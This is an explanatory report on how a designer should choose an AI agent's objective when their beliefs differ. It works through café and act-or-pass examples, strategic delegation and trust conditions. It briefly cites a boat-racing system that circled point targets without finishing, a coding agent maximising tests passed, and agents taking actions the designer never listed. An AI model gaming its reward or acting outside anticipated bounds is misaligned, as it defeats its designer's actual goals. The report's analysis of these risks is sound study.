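# Choosing an AI agent's objective in advance when designer and agent hold different beliefs

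## What does the designer choose, and what happens after she has chosen?

An AI agent that acts on someone's behalf needs an objective, which is a rule that assigns a number to each result the agent could bring about. The agent then aims for results with higher numbers. The designer has to write this rule before the agent starts work, and so before it learns anything on the job. If the agent's beliefs also differ from hers, it can make decisions she would have made differently, even if the rule captures her wishes perfectly.

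The designer is the person who writes the rule. Economists would call her the principal, and they have studied her position for decades as the principal-agent problem. Game theorists would call it a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower observes it and responds. In machine learning, where a utility function is called a "reward function", the topic is called reward design. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Singh and colleagues with formulating the problem as finding the reward function that, once an agent learns from it, yields the highest score on the designer's own reward function. *ORSO* (2024) treats the same problem as a search through a space of candidate rewards. The designer may give the agent a reward function that differs from her own. Sorg and colleagues found that this can help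 even when she knows her own exactly, notably because of limits on the policies the agent can represent. In this report, the reason for the difference is that the designer and the agent hold different beliefs.

### A café, a forecast and an order for bread

The owner of a small café has to order bread every evening for the next day. Whether that day will be busy or quiet is the state, which determines what the order is worth but is unknown when the order is placed. The possible actions are a large order and a small one. She wants an AI agent to place the order because it can read the late weather forecast, which is the signal, after she has gone home.

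Her utility function u is her profit in pounds:

| | Busy day | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Large order | 200 | 0 |
| Small order | 120 | 80 |

Before seeing a forecast, she puts the chance of a busy day at 40%, which is her prior. She believes the forecast is sunny before 80% of busy days and 20% of quiet ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, puts her posterior probability of a busy day at about 73% after a sunny forecast and about 14% after a rainy one. She compares the orders by their expected utility, the average of each order's payoffs weighted by their probabilities. After a sunny forecast, a large order is worth about £145 to her and a small one about £109. After a rainy forecast, the figures are about £29 and £86. The two orders have equal expected utility when the probability of a busy day is one half.

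The reason for using averages is a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) restate in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) if and only if they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The axioms leave the scale and the zero point free, so doubling all the numbers in the table changes no decision. Adding a £50 bonus on every busy day, whatever the order, also changes no decision, because it raises the value of both orders equally. Only the differences between actions within a state affect the choice. Bowling and colleagues extend their analysis to a designer who, like the café owner, holds the preferences while a separate agent with its own stream of observations does the maximising.

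### The order of events

Write P for the designer's probabilities and Q for the agent's. The game then runs as follows.

1. The designer picks an objective v from the available set V, which may hold every utility function or only a few that she knows how to write down.
2. The agent sees the signal s.
3. The agent updates its prior to a posterior and takes its best response a_v(s), the action with the highest value of E_Q[v(a, state) | s].
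4. The designer receives u(a_v(s), state).

The agent maximises the expected value of v under its beliefs Q, and the designer receives u. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the same sequence for a coding agent. The designer fixes a proxy reward, such as the number of software tests passed, the agent learns about its environment, and then it picks the policy that maximises the proxy. That agent learns its environment completely, so any harm comes from a bad proxy. In the café example, by contrast, the owner can write down her objective perfectly and still lose money because of what the agent believes.

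The analysis assumes that the agent learns nothing about the world from the designer's choice of v. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), which models a principal who selects among advisers with different priors, relies on a similar condition. Neither player's actions affect the other's beliefs, so the beliefs can enter the game as fixed inputs. This condition is restrictive because a capable agent that knew who wrote its objective could well infer from a heavy penalty for waste that the owner expects quiet days.

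### Working backwards from the agent's response

The designer's value for an objective is what she expects, by her own beliefs, once the agent has responded to it:

W(v) = E_P[u(a_v(s), state)]

The designer chooses v from V to maximise W(v). This problem has one maximisation inside another. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) formulates reward design the same way, with the follower's optimal behaviour as a constraint on the leader's choice. For each objective, the designer uses Q to work out what the agent would do after each signal, then scores that behaviour with P and u. She then compares the objectives by their scores.

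Suppose that the agent's training data came from cafés in railway stations, and that its prior for a busy day is 90%. It agrees with the owner about the forecast's reliability, and she gives it the faithful copy, v = u. Its posterior is 97% after a sunny forecast and 69% after a rainy one. Both are well above the break-even point, so the agent places a large order every day. The owner expects this to bring in 0.4 × £200, so W(u) is £80.

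Suppose she writes a second objective that differs only in scoring a large order on a quiet day at −200, although her true profit in that case is zero. The agent's break-even point moves from 50% to about 78%. It now places a small order after a rainy forecast and a large one after a sunny forecast, and the value rises to £112. The £200 penalty doesn't reduce this value, because she scores the result with u.

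Designers often make v different from u by accident. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system with points. The system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The café owner makes v different from u deliberately, and she can calculate how much she gains by doing so.

The objective affects her profit only through the orders that result. With two forecasts and two orders there are just four possible plans:

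| After a sunny forecast | After a rainy forecast | Owner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | £112 |
| Small | Small | £96 |
| Large | Large | £80 |
| Small | Large | £64 |

So searching through the objectives in V, however many there are, means finding which of these plans at least one of them can bring about. It also follows that a difference in beliefs does no harm until it changes a decision. With the faithful copy, an agent whose prior is between 20% and 80% orders as the owner would. Just above 80%, it orders large on rainy forecasts, and W(u) drops from £112 to £80 in one step. Wu and colleagues warn of such jumps. They explain that the follower's response does not vary continuously with its reward, so a small error in the leader's model of the follower can greatly reduce her payoff.

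### First-best value and baseline value

A figure like £80 is easier to interpret beside two reference points. The first is the first-best value, which is what the designer would expect if her own beliefs and utility determined the response to every signal. It equals the sum over signals of P(s) × max_a E_P[u(a, state) | s], which is £112 in the café. No objective can beat it, because it already assumes the action she considers best after each forecast. The second reference point assumes knowledge of more than the forecast. An owner who knew each day in advance would expect £128, which corresponds to the "best-case value" in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), where full knowledge of the environment is assumed.

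The same paper defines baseline value as the value that results if the designer deploys no agent. An agent is beneficial if it yields more than this and detrimental if it yields less. Without an agent, the café owner would send in a standing small order, worth £96. The agent with the faithful copy of her preferences earns her £80, so she would do better to switch it off, even though it reads the forecast.

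Both reference points, like W(v) itself, depend on P, the designer's beliefs. Marklund and colleagues argue for judging an agent by the designer's beliefs, or a third party's, because the agent's prior is part of what is being evaluated. Whether the designer's beliefs are the right standard in a particular case is a separate question.

### When the agent is indifferent

An objective that gives zero to every order on every day gives the agent no reason to prefer one order to the other, so every plan in the table is a best response. If the agent broke ties in the designer's favour, it would order large after sun and small after rain, and the objective would earn the full first-best value. If it broke ties against her, the same objective would earn £64, the value of the worst of the four plans.

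In what game theorists call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour; in a weak one, the follower breaks them against her. Models of pay commonly assume favourable tie-breaking. In *Hiring for An Uncertain Task* (2024), for example, an agent with two equally good actions picks the one that serves the principal. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) describes this convention as dominant in algorithmic game theory and reports the usual defence of it, due to von Stengel and Zamir, that in almost all games a leader who faces unfavourable tie-breaking can adjust her commitment to get as close as she likes to the payoff she would get under favourable tie-breaking. The paper also proves a theorem that makes this defence less reassuring. For a given follower and almost any utility function of the leader, her best commitment either involves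 no randomising or leaves the follower with tied best replies, at least one of which would hurt her.

The defence is weaker when the designer is choosing an objective. Ties are rare when payoffs are random, but the designer selects v, and under the favourable convention a search for the highest W(v) could stop at the all-zero function, which makes the agent indifferent between all its actions. Breaking a tie by adjusting v slightly also requires a suitable nearby objective in V. Wu and colleagues show that a small adjustment can fail when the leader has a limited budget of reward to hand out, and that in some ordinary problems she cannot make the follower's best response unique.

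When the agent has several best responses to a signal, W(v) uses the one that is worst for the designer, meaning the one with the lowest E_P[u(a, state) | s]. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) uses the same worst-case rule. Under this rule, an optimal choice may not exist. The resulting solution, called a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, can fail to exist because the leader may be able to approach a value but never reach it. The designer avoids this problem when there are finitely many signals and actions, because W(v) then takes only finitely many values and some objective in V attains the highest.

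### Why the two sets of beliefs differ

The café owner and her agent have different priors about how often busy days occur, and each uses the forecast to update their own prior correctly.

Two parties can also share every base rate and still disagree about what a piece of evidence means. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) models an organisation and an employee who agree on how often each state and each signal occurs, and differ only over how strongly the two are related. This is nearly the reverse of the designer's problem, because the preferences are fixed and the principal chooses how the agent interprets its evidence. Suppose the café's agent shares the owner's 40% prior but believes the forecast is uninformative. Its posterior stays at 40%, so it orders small every day, and the faithful copy is worth £96, no better than having no agent. An agent that trusts the forecast far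 too much does no harm in this example, because it orders large after a sunny forecast and small after a rainy one, as the owner wants.

The two may also differ in information rather than opinion. The agent may have read that a street market opens on Thursday, and the owner may know that roadworks start on Monday. Each would revise their beliefs on hearing the other's news. The game can include what the agent discovers after deployment as part of the signal, provided the designer can list what the agent might see and say how she would interpret it. Anything she knows that the agent does not appears as a difference between P and Q. Comparing 40% with 90% is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, but the explanation matters because a designer has reason to move her beliefs towards those of a better-informed agent and no reason to move them towards those of an agent that misreads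 its evidence.

### The contrast with hiring a person

Most of the economics of delegation is about people, who, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe, have their own utility functions. An employer cannot change an employee's utility function, so she works on his incentives. In the usual model, which *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (2022) sets out, the principal sees the outcome but not what the agent does, and the contract states what she will pay for each outcome. Because she pays for every incentive, she weighs its benefit against its cost. The designer of an AI agent chooses the utility function itself, and promising the agent 200 points costs her nothing. The forum post *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* says that AIs will probably not receive a wage. It suggests that another resource the AI cares about, such as computing power, could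 take the place of one, but the present game has no such resource.

Selling a project to the employee who runs it is a classic remedy for private information, but it does not remove a difference in beliefs. When the employee has private information about the project's cost, is risk-neutral and has enough money, the employer can reach the first-best by selling him the project for a fixed sum and letting him keep all the returns. If the café owner sold each day's profits to her agent on these terms, the agent would have the same objective as if she had given it a faithful copy of her own. It would still order large on rainy forecasts, because it would still expect a crowd.

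The objective v resembles what economists call a complete contingent contract, because it assigns a number to every action in every state. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hold that reward functions, like contracts, cannot be complete in this way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models, where the table would need an entry for every pair of input and output. The designer's game also assumes, as the pay models do, that the principal knows every action open to the agent. This assumption may suit AI worse than it suits employees. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* points out that fears of AI accidents centre on actions the designer never thought of. If the café's agent can also cancel the order or switch suppliers, the owner's table has no rows for those actions, and she computes W(v) for a smaller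 game than the one her agent is playing.

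## When is the designer's own utility function the best one to give?

If the agent shares the designer's beliefs, the designer can do no better than to give it her own utility function. In the business case, Fershtman and Judd (1987) take for granted in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* that the owner of a firm with no competitors will have her manager maximise profit, as long as risk-sharing and private information play no part. The proof of the general result is short, but it relies on several assumptions that can fail.

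### The proof

Take any signal s and any objective v. The agent's response a_v(s) is one of the available actions, so the designer cannot value it above the action that she considers best after that signal:

E_P[u(a_v(s), state) | s] ≤ max_a E_P[u(a, state) | s]

If we multiply both sides by P(s), her probability of seeing that signal, and add up over all the signals, the left side becomes W(v) and the right side becomes the first-best value. So no objective can achieve more than the first-best value, whatever the agent believes.

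Now suppose that Q = P and v = u. After each signal the agent picks the action that maximises E_Q[u(a, state) | s], which now equals E_P[u(a, state) | s]. Both sides of the inequality are then equal for every signal, so W(u) equals the first-best value, and W(u) ≥ W(v) for every v.

In this case, when the agent considers two actions equally good, the designer does too, so how the agent breaks ties doesn't matter to her. No other objective does better than her own utility function, though some may do equally well.

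### What the proof assumes

The proof works under a weaker assumption than equal beliefs. The agent chooses after seeing the signal, so it can be quite wrong about how often each signal arrives, as long as its posteriors match the designer's. Even the posteriors can differ if the same action is best under both. But agreeing only on the base rate is not enough, as with the café agent that ignored the forecast.

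The agent must also find the action with the highest expected value, which Sorg and colleagues' agents with limited policies could not always do.

The copy has to be faithful for actions the designer never considered, too. If u gives a surprising action the score she would give it on reflection, an agent with her beliefs will take that action only when it serves her. If she left the action out and the system fills in an arbitrary number, the agent no longer has a copy of u. The proof also leaves out the effort of specifying each extra detail of the objective, which might reasonably lead a designer to settle for a rougher one.

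Finally, the objective must affect her payoff only through what the agent does. The proof varies the objective v while holding the rest of the world fixed. That assumption fails if other people can learn v and respond to it. A different objective can then give her a higher payoff than her own utility function would, even when everyone agrees about the facts.

### Act or pass: a faithful copy that is worse than no agent

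The café agent with a 90% prior was worth less to its owner than no agent. The same can happen in a simpler problem, where the cut-offs are easy to calculate. An agent must either act or pass, as when a supplier nobody has dealt with makes a one-off offer. Passing pays the designer 0. Acting pays her +1 in the good state and −2 in the bad one. If p is the probability of the good state, the expected utility of acting is

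p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

which is above zero when p is above 2/3.

The designer's prior for the good state is 0.5. The agent will see a signal that is "good" or "bad" and is right 80% of the time in both states. By the designer's beliefs, each signal has probability 0.5, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.8 after a good signal and 0.2 after a bad one. Acting is worth 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4 after a good signal and 3 × 0.2 − 2 = −1.4 after a bad one. She would act only after a good signal, so the first-best value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2. The baseline value is 0, because without an agent nobody acts.

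The agent's prior for the good state is 0.9, and it agrees with her about the signal's reliability. Its posteriors are

- after a good signal, (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.973
- after a bad signal, (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.692

Both exceed 2/3, so an agent with the faithful copy acts every time.

| Signal | Designer's posterior | Value of acting, by her beliefs | Agent's posterior | Value of acting, by its beliefs |
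|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.973 | +0.92 |
| Bad | 0.2 | −1.4 | 0.692 | +0.08 |

The designer's value is W(u) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1.4) = −0.5, so she would do better with no agent. Over a hundred such decisions, she expects the fifty good signals to bring 40 gains of 1 and 10 losses of 2, for a net gain of 20. She expects the fifty bad signals to bring 10 gains of 1 and 40 losses of 2, for a net loss of 70. The agent expects to earn her 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 per decision because its prior differs from hers.

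The agent barely prefers to act after a bad signal, and a slightly less optimistic agent would not act. An agent acts only if its probability of the good state exceeds 2/3, which is odds of 2 to 1. A bad signal is four times as likely in the bad state as in the good one, so it divides the odds by four, and the agent acts on it only if its prior odds exceed 8 to 1 (a probability of about 0.889). A good signal multiplies the odds by four, so the agent acts on it if its prior odds exceed 1 to 2 (about 0.333). The faithful copy therefore earns the full 0.2 from any agent whose prior is between about 0.333 and 0.889.

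Outside that range, the designer's loss depends on the direction of the disagreement. A pessimistic agent, with a prior below a third, never acts. The outcome here is the same as having no agent, so she loses only the 0.2 that she could have gained. An agent with a prior above 0.889 always acts, and the designer falls short of the first-best value by 0.7.

A different objective can raise this agent's value back to 0.2, but the designer might not want to use one if the agent's probability of 0.9 is based on evidence she doesn't have.

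### When other players react to the objective

Giving the agent the designer's own utility function can also be suboptimal even when everyone holds the same beliefs. Suppose the agent deals with competitors who know its objective, v. Their behaviour depends on v and affects the designer's payoff. The first-best value in the proof assumes that their behaviour is fixed, so it is no longer an upper bound on the payoff the designer can get by choosing an objective.

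Economists call this strategic delegation. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces the idea back at least to Thomas Schelling's work on the commitment value of decision rules. Vickers (*Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, 1985) and Fershtman and Judd applied it to firms whose owners choose their managers' objectives.

In Fershtman and Judd's main model, two firms sell the same product. The owners choose their managers' contracts at the same time. The managers then learn the state of demand and costs and, knowing each other's contracts, decide how much to produce. Under each contract, the manager maximises α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue, with α chosen by the owner. Since profit is revenue minus cost, this equals revenue − α × cost. An owner who sets α below 1 therefore gives her manager the same objective as if she had told him to maximise profit but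 understated the cost of production.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study the same manoeuvre with software. Each user enters a production cost into a learning agent, and the agents then compete repeatedly on their users' behalf. In whole numbers, their example runs as follows. The price in pounds is 240 minus the total number of units that the two firms make, and each unit really costs £120. An agent whose objective counts the cost as x, and whose rival makes q₂ units, does best to make

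q₁ = (240 − x − q₂) / 2

If both users enter the true cost, the two equations give 40 units each. The price is £160 and each firm earns 40 × £40 = £1,600. If the first user enters £90 instead, her agent makes 60 units and her rival's agent cuts back to 30. The price falls to £150 and her true margin to £30, but she earns 60 × £30 = £1,800.

| Cost entered by each user | Units made | Price | True profits |
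|---|---|---|---|
| £120 and £120 | 40 and 40 | £160 | £1,600 and £1,600 |
| £90 and £120 | 60 and 30 | £150 | £1,800 and £900 |
| £96 and £96 | 48 and 48 | £144 | £1,152 and £1,152 |

The whole gain comes from the rival's cut in output. If the rival had stayed at 40 units, the first agent would have made 55, the price would have been £145 and her profit only £1,375. Fershtman and Judd likewise note that in their model an owner gains nothing from distorting her manager's incentives unless the other manager reacts.

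Even a slight distortion can benefit the first user. If she enters £117, she loses £2.25 when the rival does not react and gains £38 when it does. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player who adopts it. This is because a small departure from an optimum has almost no direct effect on the player's payoff, while its effect through the opponents' behaviour is usually large by comparison. Their theorem covers games in which actions vary continuously, and it assumes that opponents observe one another's preferences perfectly. For preferences observed with some error, they give a worked example but no general proof.

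The advantage may disappear once both sides use it. The last row of the table shows the equilibrium of the users' game, where neither user can gain by changing her entry alone. Both firms overproduce, and each earns £448 less than if both users had told their agents the truth, an outcome Kolumbus and Nisan compare to a prisoners' dilemma. But the outcome depends on the kind of competition. When firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that each owner sets α above 1, which makes her manager reluctant to cut prices. The rival then raises its price too, and both firms earn more than they would with profit-maximising managers. In the quantity model, the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. A designer who departs from her own utility function for strategic reasons therefore needs to know a good deal about the competition, including whether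 to make her agent more or less aggressive.

She could order the agent to produce 60 units instead of altering its objective. Fershtman and Judd reject such orders because demand is uncertain when the owner writes the contract. The owner wants her manager to respond to conditions she cannot yet see, just as the designer wants her agent to respond to the signal.

### Whether others can know the objective

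The first user would earn even more if her rival believed she had entered £90 but her agent actually used the true cost. The rival's agent would still make 30 units, while hers would make 45 and earn her £2,025. She therefore has a reason to announce one objective and install another, so rivals have a reason to doubt her announcement.

Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts. They argue that firms seldom change contracts, and that managers who met repeatedly would presumably learn one another's true incentives. In Kolumbus and Nisan's setting, the agents don't need to know each other's objectives. Each uses a regret-minimising algorithm, which adapts to what the other agent actually plays and over time does about as well as the best fixed action would have done. A real change of objective would still work against such an agent, but a false announcement would have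 no lasting effect, because the agent would respond to the 45 units.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) considers AI systems whose built-in rules restrict what they may do for a user. Such rules can act as a commitment to a counterparty who has promised nothing in return. The argument assumes that the counterparty can tell which system it faces. The paper considers this natural because firms can disclose the systems they use and personal agents can identify themselves. The assumption seems plausible for a widely sold product with published rules, but less so for an objective that a designer writes privately and can change quickly.

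### Changing the objective without predicting the play

The duopoly has a single equilibrium, so the owners can calculate the effect of each change. Many games have several, and a designer may not know which one the agents will reach. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, ask whether the people who delegate can still improve their position. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that is certain to leave each of these people at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played.

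In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same desert. Each hands the decision to a commission, which can demand the land or refrain, and can send an army or only a political leader. If only one country is armed, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both commissions would arm. The table gives the two countries' payoffs when both are armed and when neither is, followed by the scores that Oesterheld and Conitzer would have the commissions use.

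| | Both armed | Neither armed | Commissions' scores, neither armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The countries forbid their commissions to arm and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. These instructions apply only if both countries give them. The game has the same structure as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer expect the commissions to play it the same way. If they would have divided the desert peacefully, they still divide it on the same terms. If they would have gone to war, with a payoff of −3 to each country, they now make conflicting demands without arms, with a payoff of 1 to each.

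The deal needs the false score of −3. If the countries banned armies but gave their commissions their true utility functions, demanding would be better than refraining whatever the other side did, and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to get 2 because its rival would back down would refuse the deal. With the altered scores, the commissions have as much reason to avoid a clash as before, so neither country gives up an advantage it thinks it has.

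The argument assumes that the agents ignore any action that is worse than some other action whatever the others do, and that they play games of identical structure identically. The second assumption, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally, is the more doubtful. People often settle on an equilibrium because something outside the payoffs makes it stand out, such as the name of an action or a precedent. Agents that did the same might back down when the alternative is called war and stand firm when it is called a quarrel, even if the payoffs are the same.

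One designer can sometimes achieve such an improvement by changing only her own agent's instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first robot has an incentive to steal it, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. The robots must also choose between two projects, and their owners disagree about which is better. The first owner forbids her robot to steal. She also changes its scores for the projects so that the choice between them has the same structure as it had when the first robot stole and the second restricted access. The second robot, whose objective has not changed, now does best to allow free access, and both owners gain.

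Such opportunities are limited. In the desert, the countries could replace war with a quarrel only because the game included unarmed actions that the commissions would never otherwise have used. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that when agents have no such unused actions, altering their utility functions yields at best the simple kind of improvement, agreeing on a result that everyone prefers to anything the original game could produce. They also study a method in which the players commit to what they will do and pay after each result of a symbolic game, then play that game, for instance by writing moves on paper. They tested both methods on two-player games with random payoffs, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Symbolic games with payments produced larger safe improvements than altered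 utility functions did, and produced them substantially more often. But a game may have several safe improvements, and the players must then agree on one. This bargaining tended to be easier with altered utility functions.

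## Should the designer correct the agent's beliefs or defer to them?

The café owner put the chance of a busy day at 40%, so she valued her agent's standing large order at £80 a day. The agent puts the chance at 90%, which makes the same order worth £180 a day, and no other plan is worth more. If the agent is right, an objective that restrains it will cost her money.

The designer can't settle this question by judging the agent by its own beliefs, so Marklund and colleagues judge it by hers. Judged by its own beliefs, an agent with a faithful copy of her utility function always earns the first-best value, however wrong those beliefs are. Even an agent that was certain every day would be busy would earn it.

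So W(v) has to use the designer's beliefs. But she also has beliefs about the agent, including how much it is likely to know, and these can give her a reason to change her mind.

### Better informed or just different

Suppose a second agent also puts the chance of a busy day at 90%, but has read three years of till records from the owner's café, which she has never looked at. She still judges by her own beliefs, but this agent, unlike the one trained on railway stations, gives her a reason to revise P before she computes W(v), because she would probably arrive at close to 90% herself if she read the records.

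Often she won't know which kind of agent she has. Let x be her probability that the agent's 90% rests on evidence she would accept, and suppose that otherwise the figure tells her nothing. Her revised chance of a busy day is then

0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.5x

The objective that scored a large order on a quiet day at −200 made the agent order small after a rainy forecast. If the owner's original figure is right, this objective earns her £112 a day, compared with £80 from the faithful copy. If the agent's figure is right, it earns her £172, compared with £180. The penalty therefore gains her £32 a day or loses her £8, so she should keep it unless x, the probability that the agent's figure is right, is above 0.8, even if she thinks the agent is probably right.

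### Trusting the agent with every decision

Philosophers have worked out how much one person must trust another's judgement before she would hand over all her decisions. Suppose the agent shares the designer's utility function, but she doesn't yet know what it will believe when it acts. In *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), she "values" the agent if, in every possible decision problem, she expects its choice to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself. For the café owner, this would mean W(u) is never below the value of her best standing order, whatever the agent was ordering and whatever the stakes.

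Dorst and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a condition on beliefs alone, which they call total trust. Write E_Q(X) for the agent's estimate of some quantity X. The designer totally trusts the agent if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_P[X | E_Q(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

In words, if she learned only that the agent's estimate was at least t, her own estimate would be at least t as well.

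The act-or-pass problem shows why a designer who lacks total trust will want to keep some decisions for herself. Let X be the payoff from acting. The agent with the 0.9 prior estimates X at 0.92 after a good signal and 0.08 after a bad one, so its estimate is always at least 0.08. Learning this leaves the designer's own estimate at −0.5, so total trust fails. Suppose the agent must choose between X and a sure payoff between −0.5 and 0.08, such as the 0 it gets for passing. The agent always takes X, but the designer would always prefer the sure payoff. The same construction turns any failure of total trust into a decision she would rather make herself. The proof of the converse is longer.

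Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the agent to be at least as accurate as oneself. Dorst and colleagues prove this for every reasonable way of scoring estimates, meaning any score on which people expect their own honest estimates to do best. Their proof covers one quantity at a time, while *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a direct proof for all of a person's estimates together. This suggests that a designer could look at the agent's forecasting record. But a good average on one score isn't enough, since the agent could still be badly wrong about the cases in which the designer has most to lose.

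*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of an agent that deserves total trust. The designer thinks two states, *a* and *b*, are equally likely. The agent assigns a probability of 80% to *a* when the state is *a*, and 90% to *b* when the state is *b*. Two bets are available. One wins 1 in state *a* and loses 1 in state *b*, and the other does the reverse. Each bet has an expected value of 0 under the designer's beliefs.

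| True state | Agent's value for the bet on a | Agent's value for the bet on b | Bet it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | on a | +1 |
| b | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | on b | +1 |

The agent wins in both states, so the designer expects 1 from delegating.

The designer can safely delegate at other stakes too. For example, if a ticket pays £1 in state a and nothing in state b, she would buy it at any price below 50p. The agent would buy it at any price below 80p if the state is a, but only below 10p if the state is b. It therefore buys at more prices than she would when the ticket is going to win and at fewer when it is going to lose, so she never does worse by letting it choose.

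Dorst and colleagues describe an agent with the opposite habit, which gives the true state a probability of only 20%, whichever state that is. It always takes the losing bet, and delegating to it is worth −1. Its beliefs are just as informative as the good agent's, since anyone who saw them could work out the state. The designer would gladly look at this agent's beliefs, but she should not let it act on them.

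### Agreeing with the agent's numbers

Total trust allows the designer's beliefs to differ from the agent's. If she learned that the agent in the two-state example put state a at 80%, she would be certain that the state was a. An older principle, Reflection, requires her to adopt the agent's probabilities as her own when she learns them. Nobody can satisfy Reflection towards an agent that is unsure what its own opinions are. The agent in the example is unsure in this way, because in state a it gives a 20% chance to state b, where it would hold different beliefs. Once the designer learns what the agent believes, she cannot share its doubts about what it believes. Dorst and colleagues devised total trust for such cases.

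They note that, for an agent that knows what its own probabilities are, valuing it in every decision problem is equivalent to Reflection. The agents in the café and act-or-pass examples are coherent Bayesians with unusual priors, so the designer does not satisfy Reflection toward them. After a good signal, the act-or-pass agent gives the good state a probability of 0.973. The designer already knows the agent's prior, so she learns from this figure only that the signal was good, and her own probability becomes 0.8. Because she wouldn't adopt the agent's probability, there must be some decision she would not want it to make. An agent can earn her total trust if it has only seen more evidence than she has and interpreted it as she would, but not if it started from a different prior.

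### When the agent may also want something else

The designer may be unsure of the agent's utility function as well as its beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, if the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, the designer values it in every decision problem if and only if it meets a demanding condition. For every combination of beliefs and utilities she thinks the agent might have, if she learned that it had that combination, it would have to strictly prefer one act to another whenever she did. It follows that, after learning the agent's beliefs and utilities, she must think one event at least as likely as another whenever the agent thinks it more likely.

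A single exception is enough to fail the test. Suppose that under one combination the agent would choose act b where the designer would prefer act a. Now consider a choice between two new acts that amount to a and b if the agent has this combination, and give identical results if it has any other. An agent with this combination picks the one that amounts to b. The designer loses in that case and gains nothing in the others, so she would have done better to choose for herself.

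This construction requires a very large set of acts. Herrmann and colleagues assume that any two acts can be spliced, so that for any event there is a third act that follows one of them if the event happens and the other if it doesn't. They also assume that some acts yield the same outcome in every state, and that an agent which is indifferent between two acts might pick either. The construction depends mostly on the first assumption, which is hard to apply to a café agent that orders bread and is never offered side bets on its own state of mind. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that a designer should ever defer to an agent on everything, which is how Herrmann and colleagues use it, but a much weaker reason to doubt that she should let the agent order the bread.

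The theorem also deals with utility functions that depend only on outcomes. The designer's v can score the same outcome differently in different states, which gives her another way to influence the agent.

### A bet on rain

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate a narrower job with a bet on whether it will rain. A ticket costs x and pays £1 if it rains, but the designer will not know x until later. She thinks rain has a 50% chance. The agent shares her utility function and will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She considers the agent wildly underconfident. If its estimate is 60%, she is sure that it will rain, and if its estimate is 40%, she is sure that it won't.

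She should delegate without waiting to hear the price, as the following comparison shows.

| Price of the ticket | Designer alone | Agent | Her expected gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40p | Buys | Always buys | Nothing |
| 40p to 50p | Buys | Buys only if rain is coming | 20p to 25p |
| 50p to 60p | Declines | Buys only if rain is coming | 20p to 25p |
| Above 60p | Declines | Never buys | Nothing |

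The designer and the agent still disagree about what to do. Suppose the price is 90p and the agent says 60%. If the designer heard this, she would want to buy, for a guaranteed profit of 10p, but the agent declines. Even so, delegating is no worse for her than choosing alone, because without the agent's opinion she would have declined too.

A different bet would expose the disagreement, one in which the ticket costs 90p and the seller cancels the sale unless the agent says 60%. The designer would accept this bet in advance, because she believes the sale would go ahead only when rain is certain, and she would expect to make 5p. The agent would still decline. The theorem relies on tailor-made problems like this one, which lies outside the job of betting on rain.

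The café agent with a 70% prior is similar, since the owner disagrees with it after every forecast and still gets the orders she wants. A designer with a definite job in mind needs far less than total trust in the agent. She needs to know which decisions it will face, and whether the disagreement changes any of them in a way that does more harm than the agent's knowledge does good.

### The dispute over "policy alignment"

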